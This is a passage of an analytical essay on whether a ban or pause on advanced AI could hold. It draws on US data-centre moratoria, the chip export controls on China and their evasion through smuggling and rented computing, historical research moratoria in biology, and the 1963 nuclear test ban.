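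The pause may become stricter. In November Texans replaced Abbott with Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approving and building data centres. It is unclear how much of that she could impose without the legislature. If she succeeds, developers could build in neighbouring states instead. That is much easier than leaving the country, because the same companies and chips are available there and the same federal laws apply.

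The construction bill that Sanders introduced in March with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, would remove that option by halting new data centres nationwide. It has more support than it did in the spring. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for a national moratorium. Those candidates still make up fewer than one in ten members, and Trump, who wants the industry to build, could veto the bill.

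A national halt could delay AI more than any of the local measures, since American companies have planned much of their future computing at home and could not quickly find as much power abroad. But existing data centres would keep running, and unless the law also prevented upgrades, their owners could replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same electricity. Companies could also build abroad, as they did in Johor, and the share of construction that moved would probably grow the longer the halt lasted.

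## Can a few countries keep AI chips from the rest?

A country that halts AI at home can still try to slow it abroad by refusing to sell the equipment. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, the largest attempt so far to slow another country's AI development. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing they need for frontier models. The restrictions are meant to keep China behind rather than to stop the technology, but a ban on superintelligence that some states refused to join would probably rely on the same methods.

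### Where the supply can be cut

Nvidia, in California, designs most of the best AI chips but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints the circuits onto silicon discs and cuts each disc into pieces called dies. The printing requires lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron supply other essential tools.

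A die can't work faster than data reaches it, so the best chips surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The manufacturer then mounts the logic and memory on a base containing thousands of tiny wires.

Five governments acting together can therefore block the supply. The United States can restrict more than its own exports because most chip factories use American software or equipment, and it claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology.

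China has companies at most stages of chip production, including Huawei for design, SMIC for manufacture and CXMT for memory. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

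SMIC also wastes more silicon. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's dies work, against 90% of TSMC's. One defect can ruin a die, so the share that work falls exponentially as dies get larger. If 26% of dies measuring 665 square millimetres worked, about 44% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would. Huawei shrank its dies by roughly that much between its 2025 and 2026 chips, and Epoch AI thinks it probably did so to raise the share that work. However, each smaller die does less computing.

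### Four years of changing rules

The US export rules of October 2022 required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as the chips they replaced. In October 2023 officials dropped the test of connection speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with much less computing power but fast memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the model behind R1, the system that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

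American rules would have achieved less if foreign toolmakers had filled China's orders. The Dutch government had kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced of ASML's older-generation machines. Chinese factories bought heavily before the rules took effect, and ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls.

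The Trump administration then tightened some controls and loosened others. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, after China had imported almost $18 billion worth. In May it abandoned a Biden rule that would have set up worldwide licensing for chips, and in July it let H20 sales resume. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

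By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports. But Beijing was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these licensed chips.

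Washington is tightening the rules again. A regulation that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad and requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill. The measures would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, require location tracking on exported chips, and press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

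### Smuggling

Researchers count computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers combined two estimates. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which together allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the assumed detection rate. For example, if 150,000 remained after the discounts, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of fewer than 190,000, 25% would imply 600,000, and 10% would imply 1.5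 million. The researchers chose 25% as their central figure, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and in the model, a typical seller could move from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the case-based method. The two estimates are not fully independent because some chips appear in both.

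Two disputed cases make up about nine tenths of the alleged diversions. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and charged him and two colleagues over a scheme that allegedly sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. They allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. The indictment explicitly traces $510 million worth of the servers to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres appeared to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

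Customs records are another way to check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that the company had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. He acknowledged that some had reached China anyway, according to a congressman quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

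### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, by renting computing time abroad. The October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not state whether renting out computing time counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand shifted to data centres in Southeast Asia, which rented computing to China. The Commerce Department now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim the article treats with open disbelief.

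The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated China's rented computing at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expected it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The article gives China's total as 4.6 million now and 8.8 million in 2027. On these figures, rental would have overtaken smuggling as the main way around the controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of 2.8 million, with a range extending to 4.8 million.

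IFP made its forecast before the November rule, which could change the forecast a great deal. The rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to Chinese companies. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 would take more than a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A company could still run its chatbots from many small sites, but the rule counts linked sites that share their work as one, which makes it hard to split a training run. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

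The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The patterns would not show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

### What China can make itself

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. In total computing power, Huawei's output will equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia. Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

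Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. For 2026, Epoch AI expects about half of Huawei's chips to use slower, ordinary memory and about a third to use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 chips would use HBM made in China. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as China supplied, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

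Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and China has plenty of electricity to run them. But larger clusters need better software and networks, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Huawei also hopes to stack logic dies, but its first AI chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

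### How far behind are Chinese models?

The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports IFP's estimate that American models lead by only about 6.5 months, despite a 16-fold advantage in training compute. That estimate falls within the AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months.

Other measures give different results because they test different things. On Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026. On the usual rating scale, that means people preferred it about 56% of the time. But ordinary users may not notice differences that matter for hacking or research. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July, performed significantly worse than the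 newest American models on cyber tasks.

IFP calculates that a 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not distil American models. It thinks that distillation recovers about half the gap. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same amount to the lead, then

lead without distillation = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage) months.

| American compute advantage | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
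|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 7.5 times | 9.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 64 times | 19.5 months | 9.8 months |
| 256 times | 26 months | 13 months |

On these assumptions, American companies could double their lead by stopping distillation completely. To get the same result from chip controls, the government would have to raise the compute advantage from 16-fold to 256-fold.

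The controls don't account for the whole American lead, because American companies also spend far more. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that five American technology companies will make $764 billion in capital investments in 2026, about 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for the main Chinese ones. If spending alone determined compute, the American lead would be 4.7 months, and the controls would account for slightly less than 2 months of the 6.5-month lead. If Chinese companies would have spent twice as much with free access to Nvidia's chips, the controls would account for about 3.4 months. These estimates are rough because capital spending is a poor measure of training compute, but on these figures the controls have added a few months to the lead.

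Whether a lead of a few months counts as success depends on what the government wants to do with it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need in order to slow down, and getting no clear answer. A lead of 6.5 months easily covers Anthropic's six-week training delay or the 90-day wait that Amodei wants from every company. It might cover a one-year pause if China took about a year to catch up, as the AI Futures Project expects. It would not cover the five-year pause in Plan A, and no lead measured in months would be enough for a permanent ban.

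### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Huang argues that cutting off China's access to American chips pushes it to build its own industry. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) notes that he and Nvidia have a financial incentive to argue this, but some evidence supports him. Huawei's chip output has nearly doubled in a year, and CXMT has begun small-scale production of a more advanced kind of high-bandwidth memory. IFP reports that Chinese regulators have told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and have banned purchases of two chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits. A protected market could give Huawei the revenue and experience to compete abroad later.

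McGuire argues the other side in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, saying the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, followed by the limits of SMIC's machines, and more customers would not quickly solve either. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. Beijing was also pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so the controls can't have caused all of that effort.

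Both readings may be right, but for different periods. Until about 2030, the controls on tools and memory probably deprive China of more computing power than extra demand for Huawei's chips can add. After that, a larger Chinese industry could make the same controls much less effective. Loosening the rules may not reverse this, since China restricted H200 imports after the United States had allowed them.

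### Denying chips to states outside a ban

A ban on superintelligence would have some advantages over the current controls. Smuggling and rental both depend on a huge legal trade in the same chips. If member states stopped building the largest data centres, there would be fewer chips to divert and less spare capacity to rent. If they also stopped releasing more capable models, outsiders would have less to distil. But members would probably keep making AI chips for ordinary uses, and some of those would still reach outsiders.

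A coalition enforcing a ban would also need to hold together for much longer than the chip coalition has had to. The United States loosened its rules three times in 2025. After it tightened them that year, China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to get the supplies moving. A coalition enforcing a ban would have to include the countries that make the tools and also those that host data centres, such as Malaysia and Thailand, which earn money from serving Chinese customers.

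Even very tight controls would leave a determined state with enough chips for some large training runs. If Huawei produced only 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, that would still be 230,000 H100-equivalents a year. A tenth of those chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would pass 10^25 operations in less than two weeks and 10^26 in about four months. Weaker software might double those times. Chips already in the country would add to the total, whether or not a treaty's inspectors could count them. Controls could keep such a state from matching the largest American training runs for years, but not from passing the compute thresholds in the American bills.

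## What did research moratoria do when only some scientists were bound?

Export controls restrict the equipment that researchers can buy. Biologists and their funders have several times tried to halt particular experiments while the rest of the field carried on. None of these halts was legally binding everywhere. Some were voluntary, and others applied only to scientists who took government money or worked in a particular country.

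### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the work. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to copy foreign DNA inside bacteria, and many more laboratories could soon attempt such experiments.

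The following summer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists around the world to put off two types of experiment. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach has come to light.

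The halt was easy to keep. Few laboratories had the necessary enzymes and skills, and no company yet sold anything made with recombinant DNA. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and Berg himself, who were giving up experiments they could have been the first to do. Anyone who broke the halt would have had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed the breach. The halt also didn't cover most recombinant DNA work, and the signatories wanted an international meeting early the next year, so nobody expected to wait long.

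In 1939, a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its uranium findings anyway, and the effort broke down within months.

The halt of 1974 lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Their summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommended that most of the work resume with precautions that matched the risk. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few of the most dangerous remained off limits. The scientists could agree quickly because these precautions seemed safe enough and nearly all of them wanted to resume their research. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted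 similar rules for the work it paid for.

In 1978 a Harvard team and a Californian start-up, Genentech, were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team used DNA copied from human tissue. The rules required the strictest containment for this work, so the team had to travel to a British military laboratory that could provide it. Genentech built its gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and made human insulin first.

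The 2023 open letter called for AI laboratories to pause for about as long as biologists did in 1974. Frontier AI is also a small field, in which few organisations can compete. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, and their companies already had products to sell. A company can also profit from a secret model by using it internally, whereas a biologist in 1974 had little to gain from a secret experiment. AI researchers have not agreed on a safeguard, equivalent to the weakened bacterium, that would make it safe to resume.

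### Federal money for stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old, which many people consider wrong. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on stem-cell lines (self-renewing colonies of cells) that already existed, but not for work on new ones. Most of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them a poor basis for treatments. Scientists with private or state money could still work on any line, though those who also had federal money for the approved lines had to keep the two kinds of work in separate laboratories.

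Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted how many papers each year cited 16 important pre-policy papers on the cells, separating authors in the United States from authors abroad. The American share could have fallen for other reasons, such as the spread of science to other countries, so they made the same count for papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the policy did not affect RNA interference.

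An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose that American and foreign scientists each start with 100 papers a year in both fields. A few years later, foreign output has reached 300 in both, while American output has reached 150 in stem cells and 250 in RNA interference. The ratio of American to foreign output is then 0.5 in stem cells and 0.83 in RNA interference, so

American shortfall = 1 − 0.5 / 0.83 = 40%.

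The real shortfall in American output was 35–40% overall: about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By the final year, the researchers could no longer statistically distinguish American output from foreign output. The policy can explain little of the fall in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze applications for stem-cell grants.

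The recovery began at the richest universities. Output at the top 25 almost fully recovered after 2003, while other American institutions made up only part of the loss. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Scientists also worked with foreign partners, and papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind only in 2001. State money came too late to have started the recovery, since the first state grants, from New Jersey, were made in December 2005. But in 2007 states provided $250 million (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*), nearly three times what the NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 fiscal year.

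Vakili and colleagues concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found that the United States contributed to 34% of them, the same as its share in RNA interference. They disagree with Furman's team less than this suggests, because both studies find an early lag followed by a recovery. Scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years of the field, so a count that runs to 2010 gives little weight to the years when the policy did most harm.

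The 35–40% shortfall may also overstate the American loss, because it measures American output against output abroad, which the policy may have raised. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance gave them a chance to make their mark. If the policy raised foreign output by 20%, a measured shortfall of 40% would mean a true American loss of 28%.

Countries with stricter rules fell behind in embryonic stem-cell research. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained. Most of these made embryonic stem-cell research illegal but permitted other stem-cell work. The ten countries contributed to 11% of the papers on embryonic stem cells and 28% of those on other stem cells, while countries with flexible rules contributed to 54% and 43% respectively. So national bans reduced the work at home, and the field grew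 elsewhere. Scientists also found a way to avoid using embryos. Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells in 2006, and human ones in 2007, into cells much like embryonic stem cells.

President Obama lifted the limits on federal funding for stem-cell research in March 2009. Until then, donors and states could replace the federal grants because a few hundred million dollars paid for a lot of research. A similar policy for AI would barely affect the frontier companies, which pay for their training runs with private money. If a government denied AI companies chips or electricity instead, no donor could easily replace them.

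### Making viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve in nature. In 2012 two groups, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, caused an outcry by altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that the experiments led to a year-long halt in H5N1 research. About 40 flu scientists had agreed to it voluntarily.

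The American government began its own pause on 17 October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) said the pause would give officials time to weigh the risks and benefits. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) withheld new funding from projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. Scientists already doing such work under government contracts had to stop, but HHS only asked those with grants to pause.

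The pause applied to 21 projects, and officials later exempted 10 of them. Some of the exempted work adapted the MERS virus to mice so that researchers could test treatments. The exemptions reduced the damage to public health research, but they also meant that which projects stayed paused depended more on officials' judgment than on the pause's definition of the research it covered.

A dispute over coronavirus research in China shows how much discretion officials had. An NIH committee allowed American-funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology to go ahead during the pause, and the agency maintained that they fell outside the pause's definition of restricted research. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group US Right to Know, reports that some hybrid viruses made there later proved more infectious and more harmful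 in mice with some human genes. Critics say the pause should have stopped this kind of work. But officials had to judge each project by its expected result, before anyone knew the real one.

The pause extended to some work abroad, because American money also supported the Rotterdam group. But any laboratory with private or foreign funds could legally do the same experiments, even in the United States. Nobody has measured how much work moved. Few private investors have a reason to fund research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, so there was probably less replacement money than in stem-cell research.

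The pause ended after 38 months, when NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) replaced it with case-by-case review. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that some experts thought the new system left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. Burki reported in the medical press that scientists remained split over whether the benefits justified the risks. In 2019 HHS approved new bird flu work by the two groups whose ferret experiments had started the debate.

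On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until the government had a new policy. The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but it took more than 14 months. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also make the length of a pause depend on how quickly officials finished a task, and this delay is a reason to expect such a pause to run long.

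The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, turned the suspension into a permanent ban on federal funding. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that it covers any biological agent, whereas the earlier rules relied mainly on lists. Borderline projects can still get money after an independent body reviews them. An institution that breaks the rules could become ineligible for federal support for up to five years. Federally funded institutions must also monitor some of the research they pay for with other money, so the policy reaches further into private funding than the stem-cell limits did. It would not cover a company that takes no federal money.

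Any AI ban based on capability would face the same prediction problem. The "precursor characteristics" in the American bill, for instance, would require officials to make judgements much like the NIH committee's. A compute threshold avoids that problem, but it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, and the change passes to later generations. The editing tool CRISPR made it feasible in the early 2010s. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, both signers of the 1974 letter, publicly discouraged any attempt to make babies this way. That December an international summit in Washington said such attempts would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. The Statement on Superintelligence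 sets very similar conditions.

Many countries already had laws against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but China relied mainly on guidelines. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and BioNews' *from nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* links the episode to renewed calls for an international moratorium. Berg and others made one of these calls in March 2019, proposing that governments commit to a halt of perhaps five years. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

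Those three children are the only confirmed cases, which is an impressive record of restraint for a procedure that fertility clinics in dozens of countries might attempt. But the world learned of the twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition. If a clinic and the parents both kept quiet, a case might never come to light.

For about a decade, a clause in US spending bills has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial with edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who thinks the clause has "held a line" and bought time for debate. Congress has to renew the clause every year, so a single Congress could end the ban by leaving it out.

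The same clause also blocks a technique for avoiding certain inherited diseases, which combines the DNA of two parents with a small amount from an egg donor. This has already led to treatment abroad. In 2016 a New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, announced that a baby had been born after he used the technique and transferred the embryo in Mexico. R. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, fears similar "genome-editing tourism", according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026).

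Since 2025 several American companies have set out to edit embryos, and they disagree about whether to wait for the law to change. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its editing tools on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to lift the ban, and the company has promised to work only in the United States. A reporter who investigated Preventive, a San Francisco company, told KQED that it is exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Bootstrap Bio considered running trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules for clinical research. Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded another company, estimated at a 2025 meeting in California that someone with enough money could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

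Two of the companies, Bootstrap Bio and Tie's previous company, Manhattan Genomics, have since shut down over money and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Before he co-founded Preventive, Lucas Harrington estimated that editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars per embryo. Proving that it works is much harder, because CRISPR may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure about the rest.

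Medical demand for embryo editing is also very small, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already use IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year were to couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. Berry argued that the real market is enhancement, such as taller or smarter children. Intelligence depends on upbringing and a very large number of genes, so editing may not be able to raise it. If it could, demand would be far greater and a ban would be much harder to maintain.

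Parts of the industry are helping to enforce the restraint. The Broad Institute, which licenses two of the most precise editing methods, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that in 2025 three organisations that represent cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global ban. Their members mostly treat existing patients and have little to gain from edited babies, but a scandal could harm the whole field.

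### Why people stopped, or carried on

The four cases differ in what it cost to continue, who paid, and what a person who ignored the halt stood to lose.

| | Cost of entry | Who paid | Penalty for continuing | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Modest, but few had the skills | Mostly public funders | Loss of professional standing | Scientific interest, no products yet |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | Moderate | Federal government, then also states and donors | None with other money | Strong hopes for treatments |
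| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | A high-security laboratory | Mostly public funders | Loss of federal money | A few specialists |
| Heritable editing | Low for a fertility clinic | Private investors | Prison in some countries | Few patients, possibly many parents later |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Very high | Private companies | No general penalty | Very large |

Stem-cell scientists found ways to continue within three years. They believed the work was right and useful, and wealthy donors agreed. In the other three cases, most scientists either accepted the reason for stopping or saw little benefit in going on. Cost does not explain the difference. High costs help a ban by limiting the number of people who could break it, but very few people have tried embryo editing, which is the cheapest of the four for anyone with a clinic and costs less than the stem-cell research that continued.

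Public funding gives a government strong control over research only while nobody else wants to pay for it. The NIH could halt flu experiments for three years because they had no commercial value. University groups with government grants once did much of the leading work in AI, but companies now lead the field with their own money. In this respect, AI resembles the insulin race of 1978 more than the halt of 1974.

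Professional disgrace is also a much weaker deterrent in AI at present. A biologist who edits an embryo risks exclusion by journals, universities and colleagues, whereas an engineer who trains a more powerful model is more likely to be rewarded. Some AI researchers have resigned or signed appeals for a slowdown, but the profession does not treat frontier training as misconduct. Chinese researchers could also treat an American moratorium as an opportunity, as stem-cell scientists in several countries did.

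A halt on frontier AI training would be easier to monitor than the biologists' halts, because the data centre for a training run is hard to hide, whereas a clinic can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. But a single breach could also do more harm. A developer that trains one dangerous model can copy it thousands of times in a day, without the new embryo and pregnancy that each edited child requires.

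## Which treaties held when some states stayed out or cheated?

A treaty can reach further than the biologists' halts did, because each government that joins can make the rule binding on everyone in its territory. But no government has to join, most treaties let members leave, and no world police force exists to stop a member that cheats. Only some treaties have worked well despite these weaknesses.

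### The test ban of 1963

Winds carry radioactive fallout from open-air nuclear explosions around the world. By the late 1950s scientists were finding it in milk and children's teeth, and people in many countries wanted testing to end. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without signing a treaty. France did not join them and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1962 there were 178 tests, more than in any other year.

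The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators left out underground tests mainly because they could not agree on how to check for them. Aircraft can collect debris from an explosion in the air thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion can be detected from abroad mainly as a tremor, and the instruments of 1963 could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The American government wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors about seven times a year. The Soviet government suspected spying and offered no more than three visits. The compromise banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's borders. It also suited the weapons designers, who could keep testing underground.

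France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France tested in the atmosphere in Polynesia until 1974, then moved its tests underground after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty failed to end nuclear testing. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international federation of doctors, points out that all the nuclear powers kept testing underground to develop new weapons. By the usual public count, there were about 600 tests up to the end of 1963 and there have been about 1,450 since. The average rose from 32 tests a year up to 1963 to 44 a year between 1964 and 1996.

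For public health, though, the treaty was a success. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about 5% of the natural background, and fell to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. French and Chinese tests in the air after 1963 did not reverse this decline because they released only about 30 megatons, out of roughly 440 megatons for all tests in the air.

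The two states that stayed out of the test ban did little damage because the harm from fallout depends on the total amount released, so most of it stops if the large producers stop. By contrast, a single developer outside a superintelligence ban could cause all the harm that the ban's supporters fear. The test ban is therefore a better precedent for limiting harms that grow with the amount of AI in use than for preventing a single dangerous system.

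### The full test ban, still not in force

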